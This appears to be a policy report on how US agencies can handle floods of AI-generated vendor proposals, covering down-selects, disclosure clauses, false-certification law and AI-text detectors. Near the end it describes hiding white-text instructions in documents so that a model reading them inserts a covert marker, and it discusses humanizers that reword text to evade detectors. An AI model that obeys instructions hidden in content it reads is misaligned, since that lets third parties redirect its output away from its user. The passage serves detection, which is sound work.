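Suppose the invented RFP asks for three pages first, and each of three evaluators spends 20 minutes on every submission. They choose 30 firms (18 of the 20 capable ones and 12 of the other 480). Each full proposal then takes 12 hours of staff time, as before. The last column of the table shows the result if the short first phase attracted another 500 firms, none of them capable, and the evaluators made mistakes at the same rate.

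| Invented example | One phase | Two phases | Two phases, 1,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short submissions | none | 500 | 1,000 |
| Hours spent on them | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Full proposals | 500 | 30 | 42 |
| Hours spent on them | 6,000 | 360 | 504 |
| Total hours | 6,000 | 860 | 1,504 |
| Capable firms in the final round | 20 | 18 | 18 |

Even with twice as many entrants, the agency spends about a quarter of the time it would spend on 500 full proposals. It wrongly rejects two capable firms after reading three pages from each. If those mistakes are random, there is a 10% chance that one of them was the best firm.

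This comparison assumes that the one-phase RFP would also draw 500 responses. If having to write a long proposal would have deterred most of those vendors, the down-select could waste time. Evaluators could review about 72 full proposals in 860 hours, at 12 hours each, so an agency that expected only 50 would save time by skipping the first phase. The LAB's complaint about floods of low-rated first submissions suggests that this risk is real.

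Honest vendors benefit in either case. By the earlier estimates, an honest vendor that loses spends about $400 on three pages instead of $5,000 on a full proposal, while a chatbot user spends almost nothing on either.

Smith describes a first stage used by Horizon Europe in which reviewers see the research plan but not the applicant's name or institution. That may protect unknown researchers from bias, but it leaves reviewers with only prose to judge, which chatbots write well. The invented agency would do better to ask respondents to name two customers in the three pages and give an order number for each. The LAB, at the Department of Commerce, also suggests a phone interview about a written first submission.

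The usual source selection duties also apply to the first phase of an RFP, so one hour of staff time per submission may be too low an estimate, especially if the evaluation factors are vague.

### The duty to seek competition

An agency that expects 500 proposals may limit its market research to the eight vendors it already knows, but it usually may not limit competition for the contract to them. The Competition in Contracting Act normally requires "full and open competition", which section 107 of title 41 of the US Code defines as allowing all responsible sources to submit bids or proposals.

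The FAR rewrite has not removed this duty. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that a memo on the overhauled market research rules reminded buyers to comply with the Act. The FAR Council has since proposed a permanent version of Part 6, which covers competition, but a regulation cannot override a statute. The Act has exceptions, such as for an urgent need or a product that only one company can supply, but none for having too many bidders. According to the *FAR Companion*, officials who use an exception should base it on the actual circumstances and rely on their market research to explain why other firms could not do the work.

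### The rule of two

An agency can lawfully narrow a competition by reserving it for small firms, and sometimes must. Under the "rule of two", a contracting officer must reserve a contract for small businesses if the officer reasonably expects at least two responsible small businesses to make offers at fair market prices. Officials often base that expectation on responses to an RFI or sources-sought notice, so empty responses can lead to the wrong decision.

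Suppose only one of the 20 capable firms in the invented example is small. The agency should open the competition to firms of any size. But if the contracting officer believes a polished, empty response from another small firm, the officer will count two capable small firms and reserve the contract for small businesses. The 19 larger capable firms then can't bid, and the agency may receive one serious offer or none and have to start again.

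Empty responses can also hide small firms that could do the work. Suppose two of the 500 responses come from such firms, and an official reads a random 100. The chance of reading both is only about 4%. An official who misses either one may wrongly conclude that the agency need not reserve the purchase for small firms.

A form would help with both problems. The agency could ask each firm whether it counts as small for this type of work, sort the responses by that answer, and look first at small firms that named a customer. The official could then call those customers until two firms seemed capable and likely to offer a fair price. The rule requires only two such firms, so the official would have far less to read than in a full review.

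The rule applies to contracts above the "micro-purchase threshold", the limit for the smallest purchases. The FAR Council kept the rule when it overhauled Part 19 in September 2025. GSA has told its staff to use the overhauled text, and DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 26-03* confirms that the rule still applies to DHS contracts. As of November 2026, the FAR Council's list of proposed rules did not yet include a permanent version of Part 19.

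The rule's legal basis is weaker for larger purchases. According to the law firm Schwabe, statute requires the rule only up to the "simplified acquisition threshold", the limit for small purchases, and the FAR Council chose to keep it above that. Schwabe warned that a proposed four-year review of non-statutory rules could eventually remove the requirement for larger purchases. But the FAR Council has written that no rule will expire automatically and that removing one will take formal rulemaking.

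Agencies may choose whether to reserve orders for small firms under contracts that several firms already hold. Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Part 19 Overhaul* (2025) adds that a vendor cannot protest the decision to reserve such an order. Mayer Brown's *SBA Proposes Major Overhaul of Small Business Size Standards for Federal Contracts* (2026) describes an August 2026 proposal to revise the size limits that define a small firm, so an agency that relies on old market research should check that its two firms still qualify.

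### Caps and fees

An agency could try to limit how many responses each vendor sends, as NIH does with grant applications. In a Federal Register notice, NIH (2025) limited each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, to six applications per calendar year, starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants.

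NIH said AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, which could unfairly strain its review process. It added that relatively few investigators averaged more than six applications a year, so it expected the limit to affect few of them.

A year later, the total was still rising. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round and more than 35,000 for January 2027, before the deadlines for small-business grants. NIH does not mention the limit or AI in that notice, and the total might have been higher without the limit. But the limit affects few applicants, so it could not have prevented much of an increase that came mainly from the rest.

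NIH has also reduced its work per application by having review committees discuss 30–35% of applications in most meetings instead of about half, though three reviewers still write critiques of every one. Smith reports that Elsevier considered most funders' restrictions stopgaps.

A yearly cap would be harder to defend in federal contracting. A capable firm that had already sent six proposals could not compete for a seventh contract, which seems to conflict with full and open competition. A company could also get around the cap by bidding through subsidiaries, an option an individual researcher does not easily have. A limit of one proposal per firm for each RFP would probably be safer, because every firm could still compete. This limit would remove 440 of the invented 500 responses if 60 firms had sent them, but only ten if 490 firms had.

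An agency would have even more trouble justifying a limit on the total number of bidders, such as the first 50 to reply. The overhauled FAR text on research contracts originally told contracting officers to send solicitations to "only a reasonable number of responsible sources". After critics objected that this would exclude start-ups, the FAR Council dropped the phrase from its proposed rule to make the text consistent with full and open competition. Critics had also complained about the volume of responses to broad agency announcements, which are open calls for research proposals. The Council responded by clarifying that agencies can evaluate those responses under simpler procedures than those in Part 15.

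A fee would discourage weak bidders more precisely than a cap. In the earlier example, adding a $500 entry fee to the $50 cost of a chatbot response would raise the break-even chance of winning from 0.025% to 0.275%. That would deter a firm with a one-in-1,000 chance but not one with a one-in-20 chance. The fee would be hardest on small companies with little cash, and it would drive almost everyone away from an RFI, which offers no contract to win.

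Agencies probably can't charge a fee large enough to discourage weak bidders without a new law. Section 1708 of title 41 lets them charge for a copy of a solicitation, but no more than the cost of duplicating it, which is close to zero for a download.

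## Setting rules on vendors' use of AI

Even after writing good questions, an agency must decide whether vendors may use AI to answer them and whether they must disclose it. Agencies' rules have ranged from a line on a cover page to disqualification. Several of these rules burden honest vendors more than dishonest ones.

### The Framework for AI Reporting

In May 2026 the LAB at the Department of Commerce offered other agencies a ready-made disclosure clause in its Framework for AI Reporting. The clause requires a vendor to disclose whether it used AI to draft, generate or otherwise prepare any part of its response, including prices and supporting documents. The disclosure must name each tool, state whether it is proprietary, and describe what the AI did and how people checked the result. A vendor that omits this information may become ineligible for the award.

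A vendor whose response includes AI-assisted content must also affirm that it has full rights to that content, and that no licence or terms of use restrict the government's "unlimited rights" to use, disclose or distribute the response for any government purpose. Vendors that didn't use AI don't have to affirm either point. Few small firms will have read their chatbot's terms closely enough to be sure that they contain no such restriction. The wording is also awkward for a vendor whose response includes trade secrets, because it seems to assume that the government may share the response freely.

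The LAB advises each agency to decide which uses of AI are exempt, but its sample clause contains no exemptions. An agency that copied the clause unchanged would probably be asking vendors to report even the use of an AI grammar checker. No agency has to adopt the clause, which the LAB calls "merely an idea or opinion" and not formal guidance.

The LAB also wrote that neither the FAR overhaul nor any other government-wide policy covered the matter. This still appears to be true in early December 2026, although the evidence is partly indirect. Edwards (2026), in *FAR Council Issues 4 Proposed Rules Under Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Initiative*, reported the first proposed rules in June. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* covers a later batch that includes Part 15, the natural place for a rule on how vendors write proposals. Neither batch seems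 to include such a rule. In late October, Federal News Network reported that no acquisition rule covered even the agencies' own use of AI to evaluate bids. Will reported that GSA's October policy applies only when the government is buying AI, so it doesn't fill the gap either.

### Clauses from loosest to strictest

The Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR) Appendix* collects sample clauses for agencies to copy. Some come from real solicitations, and the LAB wrote others.

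One of the loosest rules comes from NASA's solicitation for SEWP VI, a large contract through which agencies can buy information technology. The contract was due to start on 1 November 2026, according to NASA's *SEWP VI Transition Updates* (2026). NASA asked offerors to list on a cover page any consultants, generative AI or subcontractors used in writing the proposal. It requested this "for informational purposes only" and set no specific penalty for omitting it. Listing AI beside consultants is sensible, since firms have long paid outsiders to write their proposals.

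NASA was stricter about copying. In NASA's *SEWP VI Draft RFP Questions and Answers*, a vendor asked whether a joint venture and one of its members would be disqualified for submitting similar proposals. NASA answered yes, and applied this to "any proposal found to be a duplication". Two unconnected vendors could conceivably break such a rule by pasting the same question into the same chatbot, though chatbots seldom give two users identical answers unless the answers are short.

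NASA's science directorate asks for more detail in ROSES, its regular call for research proposals. Proposers may use AI but must cite the program, its version, the date and time they generated the text, and how they used it. They must also cite any professional human writer. NASA warns them that an AI tool may store their prompts, which could help a competitor. The citation rule suits a researcher who generated one paragraph in one sitting, but a team that consulted a chatbot 200 times in a month would need to keep a log. NASA is still adding to its rules one programme at a time. Its *A.14 Atmosphere Several Corrections* (2026) records that a single ROSES programme gained a section on generative AI in July.

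Another sample in the Department of Commerce collection lets officials interview a vendor online for up to 30 minutes before settling its rating if they suspect that AI generated or "significantly influenced" its submission. They do not have to interview the other vendors. A different sample lets evaluators give lower technical ratings for "excessive reliance" on AI generation but does not define "excessive".

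A related sample allows lower ratings for inconsistencies in tone, style or facts, as possible signs of unsupervised AI text. Contradictory facts are a good reason to mark down any proposal, but uneven tone is a poor sign of AI, because people usually write proposals in pieces and a chatbot would probably make the tone more even. Law360's *Questions to Ask Before Drafting Proposals With AI* (2023), an article for contractors, describes teams rushing to combine contributions, subcontractors' prices and several rounds of revisions.

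The Commerce Department went further in NETS, a purchase of computer equipment and software that it estimated at up to $750 million over five years. The solicitation (Department of Commerce, 2025) asked small firms for three narratives of up to 500 words each about their experience. The AI rule, on page 13, is muddled. The department first "expressly" discourages AI, including AI-assisted writing tools, and later prohibits "unauthorized" AI-generated content without explaining how a vendor could get authorisation. But any vendor that submits the narratives certifies that it created them "without the assistance of AI technologies". The contracting officer may disqualify a vendor that fails to comply.

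One of the unattributed samples in the appendix bans generative AI from every component of a proposal, including the oral parts. The agency may compare a response with AI output and remove it if the two are "subjectively similar". Under that wording, the agency could remove a response written without AI because it resembles AI output.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, left itself the least discretion. In one of its solicitations, a firm is ineligible for evaluation and award unless its signed offer form clearly states that the firm did not use AI to generate the response.

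### Which vendors each clause catches

Suppose three firms answer the invented bridge-inspection RFP. The grammar firm wrote its own proposal and used AI to correct the English. The drafting firm had AI write the text from its engineers' notes, then checked every fact. Both of these firms have a good product. The lying firm has no product. It pasted in a chatbot's answer and denies having used AI. The table shows what would happen to each firm under each clause. "Passes" means the clause does not stop the firm, which could still lose on other grounds.

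| Clause | Grammar firm | Drafting firm | Lying firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name any AI used (SEWP VI) | Names the tool and passes | Names the tool and passes | Names nothing and passes |
| Disclose AI use or risk ineligibility (the LAB) | Passes if it realises that grammar tools count | Discloses and passes | Denies using AI and passes |
| Cite program, version, time and use (ROSES) | Cites the tool and passes | Passes, but may need a long log | Cites nothing and passes |
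| Interview suspected vendors | Probably avoids an interview | May face an interview, and should pass | Probably caught, if officials suspect it |
| Lower ratings for excessive reliance on AI | Probably safe | May lose marks for accurate text | May lose marks, if evaluators notice |
| No AI in 500-word narratives (NETS) | Cannot honestly certify | Cannot honestly certify | Certifies falsely and passes |
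| State that AI did not generate the response (NOAA) | Can probably sign | Cannot honestly sign | Signs falsely and passes |

Five of these seven clauses stop the lying firm only if someone exposes the lie. The interview works better because it tests what the firm's staff know, but officials must first suspect the right firms. If they suspected 100 of the 500 firms and two officials interviewed each one for half an hour, that would take 100 hours of staff time.

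Firms can also break the NETS and NOAA rules by accident. A firm that used AI for grammar and missed the paragraph on page 13 of NETS would make a false certification just by submitting its narratives. Under the NOAA rule, a firm that used no AI but forgot to say so would be ineligible, while a firm that lied about its use of AI would go on to evaluation.

The Commerce Department probably didn't need the AI ban to stop a firm like this one in NETS, because it also required proof that each vendor was an authorised reseller for Cisco and Dell. With each narrative, the vendor had to give a contract number, a customer contact and the value of the contract, which had to be at least $5 million. A firm with no business would have had to forge all of that. The narratives themselves were much easier to fake. Better prompts would have done more good than the ban, because all three of the department's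 prompts asked vendors to describe their "tools and methodologies", which a chatbot can do for any company.

### What a false certification can lead to

A vendor that falsely certifies that it used no AI may be prosecuted as well as lose the competition. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can be imprisoned for up to five years in most cases. A statement is material, roughly, if it is capable of influencing the agency's decision. A false certification under the NOAA rule seems to qualify, because the agency could not have considered the firm without it.

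The False Claims Act, a civil law against cheating the government out of money, is a greater danger for vendors that win. If a vendor wins a contract by lying and then sends invoices, the government can argue that the lie makes every invoice a false claim, a theory known as fraudulent inducement. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. It doesn't have to prove intent to defraud, because reckless disregard for the truth is enough. Private people can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, so an employee who saw a colleague paste in the chatbot's answer has a reason to come forward.

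The government would have trouble winning such a case over AI use alone. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a requirement isn't material just because the government labels it a condition of payment. A drafting firm that signed the NETS certification and then delivered everything it promised could argue that nobody at the agency cared who wrote the narratives. The government would also struggle to show that it had lost money. Even without a lawsuit, an agency can debar a dishonest vendor, which shuts it out of new federal contracts, usually for up to three years.

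Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue the firm that used AI to check its grammar and overlooked page 13, since it did not knowingly lie. But a careful lawyer would tell it not to submit, so a rule can deter honest firms even if nobody enforces it.

If a firm invents customers and product features and also lies about its use of AI, the inventions put it at greater risk. Law360 warned that AI-drafted text can invite allegations of fraudulent inducement if it describes features the company doesn't offer, whether or not the solicitation mentions AI. The article advised contractors to keep a record of human review for each proposal. The inventions are also easier to prove than the use of AI. An official can look up a federal contract number in minutes, but investigators might need old drafts, account records or a witness to prove that someone used a chatbot.

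These risks are smaller for an RFI. The vendor wins no contract and sends no invoices, so the False Claims Act rarely applies, but the criminal law on false statements still does.

### The United Kingdom's guidance

UK departments have had national guidance on vendors' use of AI since November 2023. The current version, *PPN 017* (2025), is a Cabinet Office procurement policy note that took effect on 24 February 2025. Whittaker's *Improving Transparency of AI Use in Public Procurement* describes it as an update for a new procurement law with no change in policy. Procurement Pathway, a civil service website, still listed it in 2026 as *PPN 017 (PA 2023)*, and there does not seem to be a later version.

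The Cabinet Office does not prohibit suppliers from using AI to write tenders, the British term for proposals. It compares the risks to those of a supplier hiring a bid writer. Under *PPN 017*, buyers may ask suppliers whether and how they used AI, and whether they checked the resulting answers for accuracy. The note includes example questions that buyers can copy, and tells buyers not to score the answers or take them into account when they assess a tender. (They may score other questions about AI, such as how a product uses it, if the tender documents explain how.)

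The LAB's clause contains no such promise. One reason for disclosure in the Department of Commerce framework is that evaluators can "account for any risks" from AI-assisted text. A vendor could reasonably suspect that an honest answer would lower its score.

The British approach could still put honest suppliers at a disadvantage. The Cabinet Office also tells buyers that a supplier's use of AI may call for extra checks, such as site visits, clarification questions or presentations, and a supplier that lies about using AI could avoid them. The note reduces this problem by asking buyers to keep the checks in proportion to the specific risk and not to discriminate between suppliers. An agency could solve it more simply by making the same checks on every finalist, whether or not the finalist disclosed using AI.

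In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, a commentary on the previous version of the note, Sanchez-Graells interprets the Cabinet Office's main concern as hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. The note describes language models as unable to identify or correct their own errors, which is out of date, since current models can often do both when asked to check their work. However, a supplier that pasted in a model's first answer probably didn't ask it to check for errors.

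In the note, the Cabinet Office also tells buyers to plan for more tenders and clarification questions, and perhaps to allow more time for them. It gave this advice 20 months before Chaudhry's remarks. The LAB hopes disclosure will help agencies spend their time on viable vendors, while the Cabinet Office largely accepts that buyers will have more to read.

### Disclosure, a ban or no rule

The LAB argues that disclosure helps evaluators see what expertise lies behind a text and encourages vendors to think about how they use AI. Disclosure could also give agencies a count of the vendors that use AI, which they lack, although self-reported figures would be too low.

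Disclosure will not help much with sorting the responses. Suppose 80% of the capable firms and 80% of the others in the invented example used AI, and all of them disclosed it. The agency would then have 400 disclosures, 16 of them from capable firms. That is 4%, the same share as among all 500 firms, so officials still would not know which responses to read first.

A ban has a better chance of reducing the number of responses, because some people who would paste in a chatbot's answer will hesitate to sign a false statement to the government. A ban could also restore some of the value that written pitches had before chatbots, because a firm would need real experience to describe it in its own words. Some purchases also depend on original thought. Markin (2025) reports that NIH will not treat grant applications "substantially developed by AI" as applicants' original ideas. That concern is reasonable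 for an agency that funds ideas, but one buying bridge-inspection software mainly needs the software to work. Even research funders have different policies. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *AI Usage in Proposals*, the Energy Department has no department-wide grant policy that bans AI or requires disclosure, and it holds researchers responsible for what they submit.

The main objection to a ban is that agencies can't enforce it. AI detectors are not reliable enough to establish on their own whether a vendor used AI, and a vendor that did can easily deny it. The ban therefore mostly burdens firms that obey it. If a proposal takes 50 hours to write by hand and 15 hours with AI, obeying the ban adds 35 hours of work, or $3,500 at $100 an hour, which a firm that lies about using AI avoids.

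A down-select works better than even a fairly successful ban. Suppose a ban deterred half of the 480 unsuitable firms and only four of the 20 capable ones. The agency would receive 256 proposals and, at 12 hours each, spend 3,072 hours on them. The two-phase purchase described earlier took 860 hours and lost two capable firms. These numbers are invented, but the ban would have to deter far more unsuitable firms to do as well.

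Bans are also likely to be hardest on the small and new firms that agencies want to attract. A large contractor has a proposal department, while a five-person software company may have an engineer who writes badly or whose first language isn't English. If a chatbot cuts the work from 50 hours to 15, responding costs that company $1,500 instead of $5,000. But in the European Commission's study of company proposals, less innovative firms also relied more on language models, so cheaper entry doesn't bring in only the vendors agencies want.

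An agency could instead make no rule about AI. Vendors are already responsible for the truth of what they submit, and evaluators already have to judge it on the stated factors. Having no rule is fair both to firms that use AI to fix grammar and to firms that use it to draft, and it gives nobody a new reason to lie. But it does nothing to reduce the number of AI-generated responses, and it gives no warning to vendors that don't know how often chatbots make things up. A vendor might also put the agency's confidential documents into a public chatbot, but the agency can forbid that directly without asking whether AI helped write the proposal.

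For the invented RFP, a statement about accuracy would probably work better than one about AI. The agency could allow any writing tool and ask a named employee of each firm to confirm that every factual claim is true and that the firm can support it on request. The grammar firm and the drafting firm could both sign. The lying firm would have to vouch for customers it doesn't have, and an official could check that claim with a phone call. A large proposal contains many facts, so the agency might limit the statement to customers, prices, staff and product features.

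An agency should probably not ask in an RFI about vendors' use of AI. Knowing which chatbot a vendor used would not help the agency decide what to buy, so the question would be hard to justify under the minimum-information rule.

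## Telling machine-written responses apart

An agency that bans AI, or just wants to read human-written responses first, has to recognise machine-written text. In some solicitations, agencies reserve the right to use an AI detector, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The best detectors now rarely confuse text written entirely by a chatbot with text written entirely by a person. They are less accurate on text that a person and a chatbot produced together, and many capable vendors probably write that way.

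### How detectors work

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so its prose tends to be predictable. Many detectors run a text through a language model and measure how well the model predicts each word. After "our team is committed to", for example, "excellence" is much more predictable than "scaffolding". A predictable text has low "perplexity" and gets a high AI score. People also write predictable prose, especially in proposals, so this method can mistake their writing for a machine's.

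*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detectors into three families. Some use simple measures of how predictable the text is. Others refine these measures, for instance by comparing the probabilities that different language models give to the same words. The rest are classifiers, which developers train, much like spam filters, on large collections of text labelled as human-written or machine-written.

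The research group Epoch AI describes the methods of three commercial products. Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers, and Pangram's developers repeatedly retrain their classifier on human texts that resemble AI writing. GPTZero uses perplexity and how much it varies within a text.

Detectors typically produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, treat this cutoff as a policy choice. An agency could cap the false positive rate (the share of human-written texts that the detector marks as AI) at 0.5%, then set the cutoff to match. With a stricter cap, the detector will miss more machine-written text.

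### Tests on unedited text

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, in six genres, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. The detector Pangram made almost no mistakes. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of the longer human passages as machine-written, and under 3% of the short reviews. Of the passages tested, the 192 résumés most resembled a vendor's account of its experience. All three products caught every machine-written résumé and flagged almost no human ones, while an older open-source classifier flagged 69% of the human ones. These results slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's best cutoff using the same passages they tested it on.

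Epoch AI tested three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, using the versions available in June 2026 at their default settings. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. When a model wrote from a short prompt, each detector missed at most two of 297 passages. When the model was given five passages by one author and asked to write another in the same style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. All three missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing.

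A vendor that gives a chatbot five old proposals and asks for another like them is doing much the same thing, perhaps only to save time. New firms have no old proposals to use, so a detector may catch them more often than established contractors.

Smaller tests have mostly given similar results. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both correctly classified all 200 human and 200 machine-written texts, but with so few human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be about 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks Pangram first and GPTZero second among seven detectors, and finds that Originality.ai flags too much human text.

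The detectors agree less often on texts of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI. The two disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled as AI and GPTZero as human. An agency whose detectors disagreed on a proposal would have no easy way to tell which was right.

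None of these tests used federal proposals, which are full of stock phrases and text copied from the solicitation. The error rates could be higher on proposals.

### Polished and disguised text

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 50,156 scientific peer reviews written with different amounts of AI help. Some of the dataset's categories closely match the invented grammar firm, which had AI correct its English, and the drafting firm, which had AI write from its engineers' notes.

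Pangram labeled 3.1% of reviews that a person wrote and a model then polished as "AI", about 22% as "mixed" and 75% as "human". GPTZero labeled 3.4% as "AI" and most of the rest as "mixed". At those rates, if 100 firms used a model to polish their proposals, Pangram would label about three as "AI", which would be wrong if the rules allowed polishing, and about 75 as "human", which would be missed violations if the rules banned all AI.

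The drafting firm would be flagged much more often. When a model expanded a person's main points into a full review, Pangram labelled 93% of the results as AI, not far below the rate for reviews with no human input. A detector would therefore flag responses from a firm that supplied and checked all the facts nearly as often as those from a firm that pasted the notice into a chatbot.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that detectors flagged AI-edited text far more often. They had a model improve the prose of 642 academic abstracts. Pangram flagged 64–80% of the edited abstracts and GPTZero 38–49%, although neither flagged any of the originals from 2013–15. These figures are probably higher than the 3% that Saha and colleagues found for several reasons. Karr and colleagues told the model to make at least some changes, while Saha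 and colleagues told it to preserve structure and meaning and counted only clear "AI" verdicts. For vendors that ask a chatbot to "improve this", the rate could fall anywhere in between. Grammarly-style corrections seem less likely to be flagged.

"Humanizers", which reword machine-written text to get it past detectors, make the results even less predictable. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI rewrites through a humanizer, Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of them. Saha and colleagues used a product from the same company, but Pangram labelled 45% of the humanized reviews as AI and another 48% as mixed. The versions and settings differed, and both detectors and humanizers change often, so an agency shouldn't rely on either figure for long. An honest firm that polished its text and then used a humanizer because it was nervous could also make its text more likely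 to be flagged. GPTZero flagged 3% of polished reviews before they were humanized and 66% afterward.

Long documents are easier to assess because a detector can check them in pieces. Saha and colleagues report that organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rejected 178 position papers in 2026, or 18% of those submitted, for substantial AI use. The organisers based their decisions on the share of each paper's passages that the detector Pangram flagged, and also considered authors' declarations and submission patterns. A full proposal would allow a similar check. The short answers that make an RFI quick to read give a detector much less text to check.

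### Writers whose first language is not English

Many warnings about AI detectors go back to a 2023 Stanford study, reported in Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). On average, the seven detectors tested wrongly flagged 61% of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-generated. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study, links the errors to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's wording is. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had more predictable wording than the others.

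Later tests of better detectors have not found this bias. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and its false-positive rate was no higher for international applicants. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech, and showed that current detectors can work without using perplexity.

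Free detectors can still be very inaccurate. Park and colleagues ran 13 open-source detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers of English. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, argues that errors remain worst for students who learned English later. That may be true of many tools, but the tests above don't support it for the best commercial ones.

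The choice of tool therefore matters. In its NETS purchase, the Department of Commerce reserved the right to use "open-source AI detection tools", a category that includes the worst performers. Binoculars, a more cautious open-source tool, flagged almost none of the human manuscripts, but in the tests by Saha and colleagues it caught only about a fifth of the reviews written entirely by newer models.

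A fair detector can still flag non-native writers more often, because they use AI more. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants, compared with 39% of domestic ones.

### How well people recognise AI writing

Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation*, a law firm's review of bid protests and other contract disputes, says that detection software "is not reliable" and that people are often better at spotting machine-written text. The best evidence for the second claim is Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), in which five people who often wrote with AI judged 300 articles, half of them machine-written. Their majority vote was wrong on only one. The readers noticed overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

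Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing did no better than chance. They flagged 57% of the machine-written articles in one batch and about half of the human ones, while rating their confidence at 4 out of 5. The practised readers were less reliable individually than as a group. One of them caught none of the 30 articles that had gone through a humanizer, and another wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the same batch.

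A panel of five would take a lot of an agency's staff time. Judging from their pay, the readers spent roughly four to eight minutes on each article, so five people reading 500 responses of similar length would need a combined 170 to 330 hours or so. One official could skim all 500 for a useful product in 125 hours.

Isley and colleagues tested five admissions officers, who are closer to ordinary evaluators. Given one essay that GPTZero labeled machine-written and one it labeled human, the officers would have picked out the machine-written one about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were machine-written, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for quality. A federal evaluator who did the same would be marking down a proposal for a reason outside the RFP's stated factors.

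Burr & Forman's claim is therefore too sweeping. It is fair for many free detectors and for polished text, but commercial detectors perform very well on unedited text. In the study by Russell and colleagues, Pangram was about as accurate as the panel and much more accurate than the untrained readers, so most officials shouldn't assume they can do better by eye.

### Other signs an evaluator can check

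An official can look for several other signs without a detector, though most of them are better evidence of something other than AI use.

**Invented contracts and citations** are the most useful sign. Suppose a response to the bridge-inspection notice cites an order from a county that has never dealt with the vendor. The false claim matters whether a chatbot or a salesman made it up, but it could also be a typing error, so the official should ask the vendor before drawing conclusions. Courts and other tribunals that hear contract disputes have likewise treated invented legal citations as a sign of careless AI use.

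A passage that only **copies requirements back** adds nothing. In *LOGMET LLC* (2025), a bid protest decided by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Air Force said a proposal parroted the solicitation and failed to address important requirements. GAO found that judgement reasonable and denied this part of the protest. Copying doesn't prove AI use, since people have always done it by hand, and a vendor may sensibly repeat a requirement before answering it.

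Near-identical passages from different vendors have several possible explanations. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often gave overlapping answers to the same prompt, and two models from one developer wrote the same motto word for word. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the strength of this evidence. When two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, they still exceeded the original study's similarity threshold 20–32% of the time. Responses to a notice all answer the same questions, so an official should look for long identical passages rather than rely on a general similarity score.

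Shared text can also suggest that supposed competitors prepared their bids together. The OECD lists identical mistakes as a warning sign, and the accounting firm Schneider Downs includes shared typos and arithmetic errors in its summary of US Justice Department guidance. Chatbots weaken some of these clues. Burr & Forman describe two litigants who cited the same nonexistent case in separate lawsuits, perhaps because two AI programs had each made it up from the name of a statute. The same wrong total in two vendors' price tables would be harder to explain without collusion.

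**File metadata** can include the author's name, the software used, and when the file was created and edited. If two rivals' files name the same author, the firms may have colluded, but they may also have hired the same consultant or used the same template. The Ohio Attorney General's *Red Flag Series No 2 Physical Clues in Bid Package* warns that such clues may arouse suspicion but aren't proof of collusion. Metadata is even weaker evidence of AI use, because text pasted from a chatbot leaves much the same traces as text pasted from last year's proposal.

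An agency could also hide instructions in a solicitation that tell a model to mark its response. According to Saha and colleagues, the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning hid instructions in white text in the papers it sent to reviewers, so that a model reading the file would put a covert marker in its review. A marker can be strong evidence that someone used a model's output, but a vendor that notices the hidden text can delete it. The method could also flag a capable firm that used AI to draft from the RFP and its own records, and the agency would find it hard to justify hidden instructions to vendors.

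### What happens if an agency rejects every flagged response

In the earlier disclosure example, 400 of the 500 vendors used AI, and 16 of those 400 were capable firms. Suppose all 400 had AI draft their responses, and a detector catches 95% of machine-drafted responses and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 380 of the 400 and one of the remaining 100, or 381 in all. The table also shows the results for a detector with a 10% false positive rate and for one that makes no mistakes.

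| Invented example | 1% false positives | 10% false positives | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged and rejected | 381 | 390 | 400 |
| Human-written responses among them | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Responses left to read | 119 | 110 | 100 |
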